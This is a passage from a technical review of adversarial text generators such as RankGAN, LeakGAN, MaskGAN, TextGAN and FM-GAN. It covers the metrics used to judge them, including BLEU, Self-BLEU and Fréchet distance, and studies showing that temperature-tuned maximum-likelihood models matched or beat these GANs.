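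In the oracle test, RankGAN lowered the NLL to 8.247 from SeqGAN's 8.736. Fifty-seven native Mandarin speakers rated RankGAN's Chinese quatrains 4.52 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.58 for SeqGAN's and 6.69 for human poems. Lin and colleagues did not have them rate poems from an MLE model. RankGAN also needed a generator pretrained with MLE, and *Learning Implicit Text Generation via Feature Matching* (2020) groups it with SeqGAN and MaliGAN on that basis.

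RankGAN scored 0.812 on BLEU-2 for the quatrains, while real poems had scored only 0.746 in the SeqGAN experiments. The two studies used different selections of poems, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, though Lin and colleagues did compare their result with SeqGAN's published score. Readers rated RankGAN's poems two points below human ones despite the higher BLEU-2 score, which is good evidence that the metric was no longer measuring what people cared about.

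### LeakGAN: the discriminator's features as a guide

SeqGAN, MaliGAN and RankGAN all give the generator a single score for text it has already written. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information*, argued that this score becomes less informative as the text gets longer. Their system, LeakGAN, also gives the generator the features from which the discriminator computes its score, and does so while the text is still being written. The name refers to this leak of information, since the generator would not see these features in a strictly adversarial setup.

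The generator has two parts, both LSTMs, called the Manager and the Worker. To choose each token, the program goes through these steps:

1. The discriminator's feature extractor reads the prefix and outputs a feature vector.
2. The Manager turns this vector into a goal, which is a direction in which the features should move.
3. The program adds up the last four goals and compresses the sum into 16 numbers.
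4. The Worker reads the latest token and outputs 16 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying these by the compressed goal gives each token its score.
5. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token.

Training adjusts the Manager so that its goals match the directions in which the features moved over the following four tokens, with more weight on moves that led to a high reward. Training also rewards the Worker for moving the features in the direction of recent goals. The generator thus gets feedback throughout the sentence.

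To deal with near-zero scores, Guo and colleagues replaced each reward with a function of its rank in the batch:

R = σ(12 · (0.5 − rank/B))

Here B is the batch size, rank 1 is the best, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sentences with scores of 0.006, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001 get rewards of 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.002. The rewards depend only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by a thousand would not change them.

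LeakGAN needed pretraining for both networks, and then more MLE training between rounds of adversarial training, for example one epoch after every 15 adversarial epochs, to keep the generator from losing variety or drifting too far from the MLE solution. Li and colleagues had also found it necessary to mix MLE with adversarial training for dialogue.

LeakGAN's reported gains were the largest of the period. With 40-token sequences, the oracle NLL was 7.191 for LeakGAN, 10.310 for SeqGAN and 10.411 for MLE. In an online test, people judged 55% of LeakGAN's news sentences to be real, compared with 24% of SeqGAN's and 65% of genuine ones. Fluent sentences could still make little sense; in one published sample, the American Medical Association announces the arrest of militants.

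Guo and colleagues pointed out that LeakGAN was already ahead of the other models during pretraining, before adversarial training began. Part of its gain therefore came from its new architecture, which the MLE baseline did not have. They also used a higher softmax temperature for training than for sampling, and lowering the temperature can raise any language model's BLEU score without adversarial training. The human test, like RankGAN's, did not include an MLE model.

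### MaskGAN: a reward for every blank

Fedus and colleagues changed the generator's task to filling in missing parts of a real text, often half of it. An encoder reads the incomplete text, including what comes after each gap, and a decoder generates the missing tokens from left to right. If the whole text is missing, the task is ordinary language modelling.

In the model by Fedus and colleagues, the discriminator scores each token separately, so the generator doesn't need rollouts to find out which word was wrong. This worked only after they also gave the discriminator the original text with its gaps. In the filled-in phrase "the director director guided the series", for example, one "director" is real and the other is generated, but either could be the generated one, since "the associate director guided" and "the director expertly guided" both make sense. Without the gaps marked, the discriminator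 gave both words the same probability of being real, so the generator got too small a penalty for the repetition.

Each token's reward is log D, where D is the discriminator's score for that token. The logarithm helps when the discriminator gives very low scores, because 0.001 and 0.006 become −6.9 and −5.1, which are easy to tell apart. A token gets credit for its own reward and the discounted rewards of later tokens, so a plausible word that leads to a poor continuation scores badly.

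A third network, the critic, predicts the total reward from each point in the text, and its predictions serve as the baseline. Adding it reduced the variance of the gradient estimates about tenfold, which substantially improved training. The critic shares nearly all its parameters with the discriminator, so it adds little overhead.

Fedus and colleagues pretrained in three stages before starting adversarial training. They first trained an ordinary language model by MLE. They then used its weights to start an MLE model for filling in blanks, and chose the best of 500 runs. Finally, they trained the discriminator on that model's output.

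Crowd workers compared film reviews generated from scratch by MaskGAN and by MaskMLE, the same blank-filling model without adversarial training. They preferred MaskGAN's review in 44% of comparisons and MaskMLE's in 18%. On short pieces of newspaper text, the result was closer, 35% to 26%. This is a better test than the ones for RankGAN and LeakGAN because the two models have the same architecture and pretraining.

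Other measurements suggest that the raters were responding to how predictable MaskGAN's text was. Its film reviews had a perplexity of 108 under the original language model, against 273 for MaskMLE's. They were also more repetitive, with about 88% of four-word sequences unique, compared with 93% for MaskMLE. MaskGAN's perplexity on real text rose steadily during adversarial training and reached 400 in the model that produced the final samples, several times the level at the end of pretraining. Fedus and colleagues acknowledged some mode collapse. An ordinary model also produces more predictable and less varied text when sampled at a lower temperature, but their human evaluation did not include such a model.

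### The Gumbel-softmax and the giveaway of soft vectors

The continuous methods avoid rewards. They represent each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. The generator outputs an approximation of this vector that can change by small amounts.

The Gumbel-softmax, which two research groups published independently in 2016, approximates a random draw. It builds on an old sampling trick that adds random noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest total. The noise has the form −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1, so the trick picks each token with exactly the right probability. The Gumbel-softmax replaces the choice of the largest total with a softmax at temperature τ, which has a derivative.

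Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the noise for this draw is 0.2, 1.5 and −0.4.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| After adding the noise | −0.31 | 0.30 | −2.70 |
| Ordinary sample (one-hot) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.000 |

At τ = 0.1 the output is nearly a real token, so the bias is small, but the output hardly responds to small changes in the log-probabilities. The derivative of token 2's entry with respect to its own log-probability falls from 0.23 at τ = 1 to 0.02 at τ = 0.1. Over many draws, a low temperature gives gradients that are mostly close to zero and occasionally huge. The trade-off between noise and bias remains, and the temperature now controls it.

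In *GANs for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-Softmax Distribution*, Kusner and Hernández-Lobato (2016) used the Gumbel-softmax method to train a GAN on short expressions from a small artificial grammar. The method did not transfer well to real sentences. Fedus and colleagues wrote in 2018 that such approximations had yet to show strong results in GANs for discrete data. In Chen and colleagues' test on news text, human judges gave a Gumbel-softmax GAN 2.52 out of 5 and a plain MLE model 2.54.

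One reason is that a discriminator can easily tell soft vectors from real text. Real text consists of one-hot vectors, whose squared entries add up to 1. For the τ = 1 vector in the table, they add up to 0.51. A discriminator could label every sample correctly using this check alone, without learning anything about language. Converting tokens to word embeddings, which are shorter vectors that represent words, doesn't hide the difference, because a blend of several embeddings lies between the points for real words.

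When real and generated samples never overlap, a discriminator can separate them perfectly, and the JS divergence between them stays at its maximum of log 2. Making the vectors slightly sharper or the words slightly better doesn't change that value, so an ideal discriminator gives the generator no gradient. When an imperfect discriminator does provide a gradient, the easiest way for the generator to raise its score is to put nearly all the probability on one token, whether or not it is a good one.

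### Wasserstein critics on characters

The Wasserstein distance avoids this flat region. It is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, like shifting a heap of earth. If the real data is always the one-hot vector (0, 1, 0) and the generator always outputs (0.34, 0.63, 0.03), the Wasserstein distance is 0.50. If the generator sharpens its output to (0.10, 0.88, 0.02), the distance falls to 0.16, while the JS divergence stays at log 2. A Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator with a critic, which outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability. Training limits how steeply this score can change, so that the average gap between real and generated scores approximates the distance.

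Gulrajani and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, trained a character-level text generator. It took random noise as input and output 32 characters at once, each as a softmax vector, and these vectors went straight to the critic without sampling. The program picked the most probable character in each position only when a person wanted to read the result. The method needed no pretraining, which was unusual. The output looked somewhat like English but had many spelling mistakes, presumably because the generator produced each character without using the characters picked for neighbouring positions as input.

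Two other groups brought similar training to recurrent generators in 2017. Press and colleagues generated text without any pretraining, and Rajeswar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language*, fed the generator's word probabilities directly to the discriminator. Fedus and colleagues pointed out that Rajeswar and colleagues had fixed the recurrent network's inputs in advance to keep the computation continuous. Unlike an ordinary language model, this generator therefore did not take each word it had produced as input when generating the next.

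Chen and colleagues wrote that, for text, the gradient still vanishes after a few iterations when the Wasserstein distance is used, even with the usual limits on the critic's steepness. They cited earlier experiments on code-breaking. Their claim is hard to reconcile with the character-level results, unless the method succeeded there because the snippets were short and the alphabet was small, which gives a critic far fewer ways to tell real text from generated text.

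### TextGAN and FM-GAN: matching features

TextGAN, by Zhang and colleagues, gives the generator an easier task than fooling the discriminator. The discriminator is a convolutional network that reduces each sentence to 900 features, and the generator is trained to produce sentences whose features have the same distribution as those of real sentences. The discriminator is still trained to tell the two apart, and also to find features that are hard to match.

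The measure of mismatch is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity k(x, y), which is 1 when two feature vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average k within the real set + average k within the generated set − 2 · average k between the sets

Suppose sentences have one feature, which is −1 in half the real sentences and +1 in the other half, and the generator always produces 0. Both sets have a mean of 0, so comparing averages would not reveal the difference. If similarity is measured by k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2), its average is 0.57 within the real set, 1 within the generated set and 0.61 between them. MMD² is then 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35. It falls to zero only when the generator also produces −1 and +1 equally often. MMD therefore penalizes a generator that keeps writing the same kind of sentence, which SeqGAN's reward did not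 guarantee.

TextGAN's generator starts from a random vector and takes the highest-scoring word at each step, so the starting vector is the only source of randomness. During training, it replaces the chosen word with an average of word embeddings, weighted by a sharpened softmax. Zhang and colleagues pretrained the generator as part of an autoencoder, a model that compresses a sentence and reconstructs it. They pretrained the discriminator to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped, which requires using word order.

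Zhang and colleagues trained TextGAN on a mixture of novels and scientific abstracts. It scored 0.13 on BLEU-4, against SeqGAN's 0.04, and 0.49 on BLEU-3, against 0.30. They also compared it with two kinds of autoencoder, but not with an ordinary MLE language model. One sample reads "this problem achieves less interesting choices of convergence guarantees on turing machine learning". The discriminator still gave generated sentences a probability of only about 0.05 of being real. Zhang and colleagues guessed that the generator was stuck at a point where any small change increased its loss.

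A year later, Chen and colleagues, some of whom had worked on TextGAN, reported that it was hard to train, tended to write short sentences, and depended on how quickly k fell with distance, which was difficult to set. Their replacement, FM-GAN, compares features by a form of the Wasserstein distance. It takes equal-sized batches of real and generated sentences, measures the difference between two sentences as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their features, and pairs real sentences with generated ones so that the total difference is as small as possible.

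Suppose there are two real sentences, A and B. One generated sentence resembles A, at a distance of 0.1, the other resembles B, at a distance of 0.2, and the mismatched pairs are at least 0.7 apart. The best pairing has an average distance of 0.15. If both generated sentences were instead 0.1 from A and 0.7 from B, one of them would still have to pair with B, and the average would rise to 0.4. The feature extractor learns to increase this average distance, and the generator learns to reduce it. The program solves the pairing problem directly, so it doesn't rely on a critic to approximate the distance.

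Ten judges rated 100 news sentences from each system on a scale from 0 to 5. FM-GAN scored 3.72, LeakGAN 3.41, TextGAN 3.03 and real sentences 4.21. FM-GAN's published samples are smoother than LeakGAN's, but they ramble. One goes from looking forward to "the top of the world" to a statement that this is how we're in the future.

A second experiment better isolates the effect of the new distance. Chen and colleagues replaced the adversarial loss with their own in an existing system that turns positive restaurant reviews into negative ones and vice versa. The share of reviews with the intended sentiment, as measured by an automatic classifier, rose from 80.6% to 89.8%. They reported that this version needed no pretraining, and their general algorithm does not include a pretraining step.

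In 2020, *Learning Implicit Text Generation via Feature Matching* removed the learned discriminator and instead matched features from BERT, an existing language model. This eliminated the unstable contest between generator and discriminator and the need to pretrain the generator, but the method was no longer adversarial.

### RelGAN

RelGAN (Nie, Narodytska and Patel, 2019) returned to the Gumbel-softmax and tried to improve it with a better generator and discriminator. The generator replaced the LSTM with a relational memory, a set of memory slots that exchange information through attention, to help it keep track of longer sentences. The discriminator embedded each sentence in several ways and scored each version, which gave the generator several signals to learn from. The temperature started high, when smooth gradients matter most, and fell during training until the soft vectors were almost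 one-hot. The generator still needed MLE pretraining. Nie and colleagues reported better quality and variety than earlier language GANs, and they could trade one for the other by changing the final temperature.

### Goldberg's review of a preprint

Researchers had been arguing about such claims for two years when RelGAN appeared. In June 2017 Yoav Goldberg, a specialist in natural language processing at Bar-Ilan University, published a blog post called "An Adversarial Review of 'Adversarial Generation of Natural Language'", criticizing the preprint by Rajeswar and colleagues. He thought that having the discriminator read word probabilities might be a useful trick and that a modest paper about it would have been fine. But he objected to the title and the claims, because the samples were short and often ungrammatical, and success on small artificial grammars was weak evidence about natural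 language. He also complained that well-known laboratories were using preprints to claim credit for ideas before anyone had reviewed the evidence.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied that the fast, open exchange of ideas through preprints was worth far more to the field than the protection that slow peer review offered. Goldberg answered that he objected to claims that went beyond the results, not to preprints or neural networks.

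The two were partly arguing about different things, since preprints can be good for a field even when a particular one overstates its results. Goldberg had the stronger case on the evidence, and the problem was not limited to one paper. The people who rated RankGAN's poems and LeakGAN's news sentences never saw text from a maximum-likelihood model, so their ratings could show only that one language GAN was better than another.

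## Tests that counted diversity as well as quality, 2018

Most early evidence for language GANs came from tests that measured only the quality of individual sentences. A generator that had learned only ten excellent sentences could have done very well on the oracle test, on BLEU, and with raters who saw one sentence at a time. During 2018 several research groups began to measure diversity too, and some also tuned the maximum-likelihood baseline properly. In these comparisons the GANs' advantage largely disappeared.

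### BLEU and Self-BLEU

BLEU comes from machine translation, where it compares a program's output with a few correct translations. BLEU-N takes the fraction of the output's single words that occur in the references, the fraction of its two-word runs that do, and so on up to runs of N words, and combines these fractions by a geometric mean. (It also limits the credit for repeating a word and penalises output that is too short.)

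Suppose the references are "the dog barked at the cat" and "a boy sat by the river", and the output is "the dog barked at the river". All of its words and two-word sequences appear in the references, as do three of its four three-word sequences and two of its three four-word sequences. BLEU-4 is the fourth root of 1 × 1 × 0.75 × 0.67, or 0.84.

A program that writes freely has no particular sentence to match, so researchers used the whole test set as the reference. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) lists two flaws in this method: a generator that just repeats one sentence from the corpus scores 100%, and one that writes a good new phrase loses credit because the phrase isn't in the corpus.

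BLEU-N also doesn't check any sequence longer than N words. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues showed this with a 5-gram model, an old-fashioned table of counts used to pick each word based only on the previous four. On news text it scored 20.67 out of 100 on BLEU-5, almost the same as real text at 20.73, even though its samples were very poor. It scored so well because it builds its output largely from five-word runs counted in real text, and BLEU-5 checks for those runs.

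Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) proposed Self-BLEU, a measure of diversity, in *Texygen*. It scores each generated sentence with BLEU, using all the other generated sentences as references, and averages the results. A generator that always produces the same sentence scores 1, so a high Self-BLEU means low diversity.

The Self-BLEU of real text is a more sensible target than the lowest possible score, since real text repeats itself to some extent and random words would score close to 0. The 5-gram model also passed this test, scoring 19.73 against 20.73 for real text.

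Self-BLEU figures from different papers may not be comparable either. On the same news corpus, Lu and colleagues gave SeqGAN a BLEU-4 of 0.178 and a Self-BLEU-4 of 0.463, while *Improving Adversarial Text Generation by Modeling the Distant Future* (2020) reports a similar BLEU-4 of 0.164 but a Self-BLEU-4 of 0.139. One possible reason is a difference in the number of generated sentences, since comparing each sentence with more of the others produces more matches. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* notes that the Texygen paper doesn't make this number clear. Researchers also have a reason to keep it small, because the computation Self-BLEU requires grows with its square, as *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) points out. Self-BLEU became popular anyway. *A survey on text generation using generative adversarial networks* (2022)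 lists several later GANs whose creators reported it together with BLEU, and *Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (2024) still presents it as a measure of diversity.

### The Texygen benchmark

Texygen is an open-source platform for running many text generators under the same conditions. Zhu and colleagues, from the research group that invented SeqGAN and LeakGAN, trained each model on 10,000 image captions. Nearly every model had 80 epochs of MLE pretraining, and the GANs then had 100 epochs of adversarial training.

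| Model | BLEU-5 on test captions (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| MLE | 0.189 | 0.408 |
| SeqGAN | 0.180 | 0.489 |
| MaliGAN | 0.159 | 0.437 |
| RankGAN | 0.156 | 0.618 |
| TextGAN | 0.207 | 0.746 |
| LeakGAN | 0.230 | 0.780 |

MLE beat SeqGAN, MaliGAN and RankGAN on both quality and diversity. TextGAN and LeakGAN had higher BLEU scores than MLE but much less diversity. The Gumbel-softmax GAN is missing from the results because it produced no meaningful sentences.

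During training, Zhu and colleagues also tracked EmbSim, a measure that compares how words relate to each other in generated and real text. Every GAN got its best EmbSim score during pretraining. Once adversarial training began, LeakGAN's score held steady and the other GANs' scores fell.

These were single runs with little tuning, so small differences mean little. A month later, Lu and colleagues published results for the same captions in which LeakGAN's Self-BLEU-5 was 0.510 instead of 0.780, while the other models in the table had the same scores as before. They also tried BLEU itself as the reward for a policy gradient. The resulting texts all followed one pattern, and the researchers left that system out of their comparison.

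Zhu and colleagues' other new measure, NLL-test, mirrors the score from SeqGAN's oracle test, which they called NLL-oracle. It averages over real text instead of generated text, and uses the generator's probabilities q:

NLL-test = −E(log q(Y))

This is the forward KL divergence plus a constant, so it rises when the generator gives low probability to text that people write. NLL-oracle is the reverse KL divergence without the entropy term, which Huszár said encourages variety.

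Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2019), in *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models*, later computed both scores on the oracle task. SeqGAN did better than MLE on NLL-oracle, the measure Yu and colleagues had reported, with 163.2 nats per sequence against 167.0. It did worse on NLL-test, with 155.4 against 141.9, so its gain in quality came with a larger loss of coverage.

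Montahaei and colleagues acknowledged that NLL-test is a hard test for a GAN, because MLE optimises the same quantity. A good score also doesn't guarantee good output, since forward KL only lightly penalises a model for generating poor text.

### Scores that use a trained model

Three other measures rely on a separate neural network to judge the text.

The language-model score measures how well a language model trained on real text predicts the generated text. Fluent output scores well, but so does the output of a generator that repeats a few very likely sentences. Cífka, Alfonseca and colleagues (2018), in *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none*, suggested comparing the score with that of real text. If the generated text scores better, the generator has probably lost variety.

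To compute the reverse language-model score, researchers train a new language model on the generated text and measure how well it predicts real text. If the generated text never mentions football, the new model will predict football reports badly. Poor-quality text also worsens the score, so the score reflects both quality and diversity but doesn't separate them. The test requires a lot of computation because each generator needs a newly trained model, and the result depends on how good that model is.

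The Fréchet distance uses a network that turns each sentence into a vector. Cífka and colleagues, who believed they were the first to apply it to text, used a sentence encoder called InferSent, which outputs 4,096 numbers per sentence. They encoded 10,000 real and 10,000 generated sentences, and compared the means (m) and covariances (C) of the two sets:

FD = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

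Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. In the example used earlier for MMD, the feature is −1 or +1 equally often in real sentences and always 0 in generated ones. The means agree, but the standard deviations are 1 and 0, so the distance is 1, which reflects the generated sentences' lack of variety. However, the formula treats both sets as normal distributions, which they need not be. A generator whose feature follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 would get a perfect score, even though no real sentence has a value near 0.

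De Masson d'Autume and colleagues later used a different encoder and called the measure the Fréchet embedding distance. They found that sentence length affects the score, so a comparison is fair only if the models write sentences of similar lengths.

Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, tested the measures themselves by damaging real text in known ways. To imitate mode collapse, they kept sentences on only some of the topics in a corpus. They also deleted random words and swapped random words around.

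| Damage | BLEU-4 | Fréchet distance | Reverse language-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing topics | No useful response | Strong response | Strong response |
| Deleted words | Weak response | Strong response | Clear response |
| Swapped words | Strong response | Weak response | Clear response |

Self-BLEU also failed to detect the loss of topics, because it measures repeated phrases and a generator that writes only about politics can still vary its phrasing. None of the measures would detect a generator that had memorised its training data.

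### GANs after a systematic search

Semeniuta and colleagues then used these measures to compare GANs with an ordinary language model. Earlier papers had usually reported the best result of a single run, which can mislead when a method is sensitive to its settings and random starting point. For each model, the team tried 100 random combinations of settings, chose the best by Fréchet distance, and trained that version seven more times. The training data was about 600,000 short, simple sentences. Human raters also scored 200 samples from each model on how grammatical and understandable they were, using a scale of 1 to 5, and gave real sentences a score of 4.27.

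| Model | BLEU-4 | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Language-model score (lower is better) | Reverse score (lower is better) | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 0.204 | 0.273 | 28.7 | 80.3 | 3.37 |
| SeqGAN, one reward per sentence | 0.225 | 0.316 | 27.1 | 94.6 | 3.49 |
| SeqGAN, one reward per token | 0.192 | 0.364 | 37.5 | 80.7 | 3.27 |
| SeqGAN with rollouts | 0.213 | 0.348 | 61.7 | 106.6 | 2.78 |
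| LeakGAN, simplified | 0.210 | 0.352 | 35.9 | 99.5 | 3.22 |
| Continuous GAN with an LSTM | 0.197 | 1.464 | 221 | 2,273 | 1.40 |

The continuous GAN passes soft vectors to a critic and has no pretraining. One of its samples reads "a little girl is wearing dogss". Its BLEU-4 is almost the same as MLE's, but it is far behind on every other measure. On BLEU alone, SeqGAN with rollouts would rank above MLE, although raters scored it much lower.

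Methods that had seemed important did not help in these tests. SeqGAN did better with one reward for the whole sentence than with rollouts. LeakGAN's generator got a rating of 3.35 when it couldn't read the discriminator's features, slightly above the version in the table, which could. Semeniuta and colleagues had left out LeakGAN's Manager and Worker, so the full design might still work, but this result suggests that the leaked features wouldn't be the reason.

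The closest results were between MLE and the simplest SeqGAN. SeqGAN had slightly better language-model scores, and its human ratings were 0.12 higher, well within the variation between its seven runs (standard deviation 0.22). MLE did better on Fréchet distance and the reverse score. Semeniuta and colleagues concluded that no GAN was convincingly better than MLE, but that MLE was not convincingly better than this SeqGAN either.

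Low learning rates for the generator's adversarial phase did best in the search, and the lowest rate, which meant hardly any adversarial training, gave the best Fréchet distance. Since the search could also have selected higher rates, this more strongly suggests that adversarial updates mostly did harm by that measure.

### GANs scored as language models

Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, wanted a single standard score for GANs and ordinary language models. Some GANs output only characters, without probabilities. To estimate the probabilities, Tevet and colleagues gave the generator a piece of real text, had it produce the next character 2,000 times, and counted how often each character came up.

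A worst-case bound would require about 4.3 million repetitions to estimate every probability to within 0.001, but in practice the estimates stabilized after 1,600. SeqGAN does provide exact probabilities, and compared with the values calculated from them, the estimates were about 0.1 bits too high.

The models trained on Wikipedia text reduced to 26 letters and the space. The score is the average number of bits needed to predict each character, and lower is better. Guessing at random gives 4.75 bits.

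| Model | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Best language model at the time | 1.19 |
| LSTM variant without regularisation | 1.40 |
| SeqGAN after MLE pretraining only | 1.85 |
| SeqGAN after adversarial training | 1.99 |
| Recurrent GAN without pretraining | 3.31 (estimated) |

Adversarial training made SeqGAN's score worse by 0.14 bits per character, and the score kept worsening as training continued. This adds up to 14 bits over 100 characters, which makes a typical piece of real text of that length about 16,000 times less probable under the model.

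Comparing SeqGAN before and after adversarial training is more informative than comparing it with the best language models, because its pretrained generator was already far behind them. The test still puts GANs at a disadvantage. It always supplies real text as the prefix, so exposure bias can't affect the result, and removing exposure bias was the main argument for GANs. Tevet and colleagues acknowledged this. They also looked at samples, which do depend on the generator's own prefixes, and thought adversarial training had made them slightly worse.

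### The temperature sweep

SeqGAN's mixed result against MLE is hard to interpret because lowering the softmax temperature also improves quality and reduces variety. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 changed probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If adversarial training made the same change, the output would probably look better, but the original model could produce the same output at a lower temperature.

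In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) compared models using what they called a temperature sweep. They sampled each model at a range of temperatures, measured quality and diversity at each one, and plotted the results as a curve. If one model's curve is better everywhere, that model is better whatever balance of quality and diversity someone wants. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the use. The group included William Fedus, who had led the work on MaskGAN.

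At a temperature of 1, their MLE model wrote grammatical news sentences that often made little sense as a whole. At 2, the sentences were no longer grammatical. At 0.7, they were good and still varied, and at 0, the model wrote the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

To give adversarial training a fair chance, Caccia and colleagues built their own GAN, partly because most of the official code for earlier GANs was prone to extreme mode collapse, which made the published results hard to reproduce. Their system offered most of the improvements from earlier papers as optional components, including LeakGAN's leaked features, MaskGAN's per-token reward and learned baseline, a bonus for variety, and MLE training between adversarial rounds. They ran 300 trials to find the best combination and settings. The MLE model used the same code with adversarial training switched off, and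 got only one-sixth as many trials.

They began with SeqGAN's oracle test:

| Model | Oracle NLL (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| MLE, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN (20-token sequences) | 7.04 |
| MLE, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| MLE, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

Two years of adversarial methods had lowered the oracle score from about 9 to about 7. Changing one sampling parameter lowered it to 5.50, even though the MLE model used was slightly worse than the one in the SeqGAN paper. The best score in the table came from a model that wrote the same sequence every time, so the oracle score alone could not show that a GAN had learned the language better than MLE.

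The table doesn't measure diversity either, so it doesn't show that MLE at a temperature of 0.4 was a better model than LeakGAN. To take diversity into account, Caccia and colleagues plotted the oracle score against NLL-test for each temperature. MLE was better than SeqGAN, LeakGAN and their own GAN across the whole range. Only cooperative training matched it, and that method does without the contest between generator and discriminator.

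### The comparison on news text

The next test used news sentences of up to about 50 words. The GAN scores below come from Lu and colleagues.

| Model | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| MLE, temperature 0.8 (Caccia and colleagues) | 0.32 | 0.41 |
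| MLE, standard (Lu and colleagues) | 0.13 | 0.17 |

LeakGAN had the best quality scores of any GAN, but cooled MLE beat it on both quality (BLEU) and diversity (Self-BLEU). By these measures, cooled MLE is better no matter how quality is weighted against diversity.

Cooled MLE has a much higher BLEU-5 than SeqGAN, 0.32 against 0.09, but SeqGAN has the lower Self-BLEU-5, 0.27 against 0.41. These two points don't show whether MLE is the better model or has only traded variety for quality. However, the standard MLE model that Lu and colleagues trained, which is warmer, scored 0.13 and 0.17, better than SeqGAN on both measures. The sweep fills in the points between these temperatures, and Caccia and colleagues found MLE ahead of all the GANs in the table along the curve.

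MLE had a tuning advantage in the table because Caccia and colleagues searched for good settings for their own MLE model, while Lu and colleagues trained the GANs with one standard setup. The comparison with the 300-trial GAN doesn't have this problem. In that comparison, Caccia and colleagues measured quality with the language-model score and diversity with the reverse score, and MLE was again better everywhere.

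Caccia and colleagues also tested FM-GAN, using the best model its inventors could provide. FM-GAN starts each sentence from random noise, so its output still varies at a temperature of 0. They therefore reduced the noise as well as the temperature to give FM-GAN the best possible curve, but MLE still did better.

BLEU was still a poor measure of quality in this comparison. At a temperature of about 0.95, the MLE model had the same BLEU scores as real text, but its sentences made little sense. To get consistently good samples, Caccia and colleagues had to lower the temperature until BLEU-5 was twice that of real text. Evidently, a model has to use common phrases much more than people do before its sentences make sense. The two-sided comparison still works because it applies the same flawed measure to every model, but the scores don't show how close a model's text is to human writing.

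Montahaei and colleagues ran their own temperature sweeps on captions, news and film reviews, with SeqGAN, MaliGAN and RankGAN trained in Texygen. On news, MLE came first, followed by MaliGAN, RankGAN and SeqGAN. They also proposed MS-Jaccard, a measure that combines quality and diversity. It counts how often each run of words occurs per sentence in real and generated text, adds up the smaller count for each run, and divides by the sum of the larger counts. A phrase that occurs 0.3 times per sentence in real text and 0.1 times in generated text adds 0.1 to the numerator and 0.3 to the denominator, so using a phrase too often or too rarely lowers the score. On captions, RankGAN had a higher BLEU-4 than MLE (0.569 against 0.507) but a much lower MS-Jaccard for runs of up to four words (0.224 against 0.322).

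### How the generators lost variety

Mode collapse in text can mean that a generator keeps writing the same sentences, or that it writes varied sentences but neglects part of the language. Self-BLEU mainly measures the repetition. TextGAN scored 0.96 on news, an extreme case in which nearly every phrase recurred in other sentences. LeakGAN scored 0.51, about twice the value for real text.

SeqGAN's score of 0.27 is close to the 0.24 of real text, so by this measure it had hardly collapsed. In Semeniuta and colleagues' experiment, the simplest SeqGAN also had almost the same Self-BLEU-4 as MLE (0.226 against 0.210). But its reverse score was worse (94.6 against 80.3), which is consistent with a generator that omits some of what people write without repeating itself much.

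Caccia and colleagues found when their GAN lost diversity by tracking the entropy of its output, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. Entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training replaced MLE pretraining, and NLL-test jumped at the same point. The generator concentrated its probability on fewer choices, which made its samples look better but left less probability for real text.

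SeqGAN's training rule helps to explain the drop. While the discriminator is fixed, the generator is trained to maximise Σ q(Y) · D(Y). This sum is largest when all the probability is on the sentence with the highest score. Only the next discriminator update, which can lower that sentence's score, stops the generator from concentrating more probability on it. Lu and colleagues also attributed mode collapse to REINFORCE, because it keeps raising the probability of tokens that the discriminator scores highly.

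Guo and colleagues had tried to keep LeakGAN's output varied by raising the temperature during training. Caccia and colleagues trained 30 GANs that differed only in this temperature and found that raising it made the output less varied at the normal temperature, because the generator adapted by making its scores more extreme.

They also checked that the result didn't depend on using temperature to trade variety for quality. Changing the temperature affects each word separately, which isn't quite the same as favouring sentences that are likely as a whole. One alternative is to generate many sentences and keep only those to which the model assigns a high probability. Another is stochastic beam search, which extends several sampled sentences in parallel and keeps the likeliest at every step. Both gave slightly better results than temperature but needed much more computation or offered coarser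 control, and MLE beat the GAN with these methods too.

### Was exposure bias the smaller problem?

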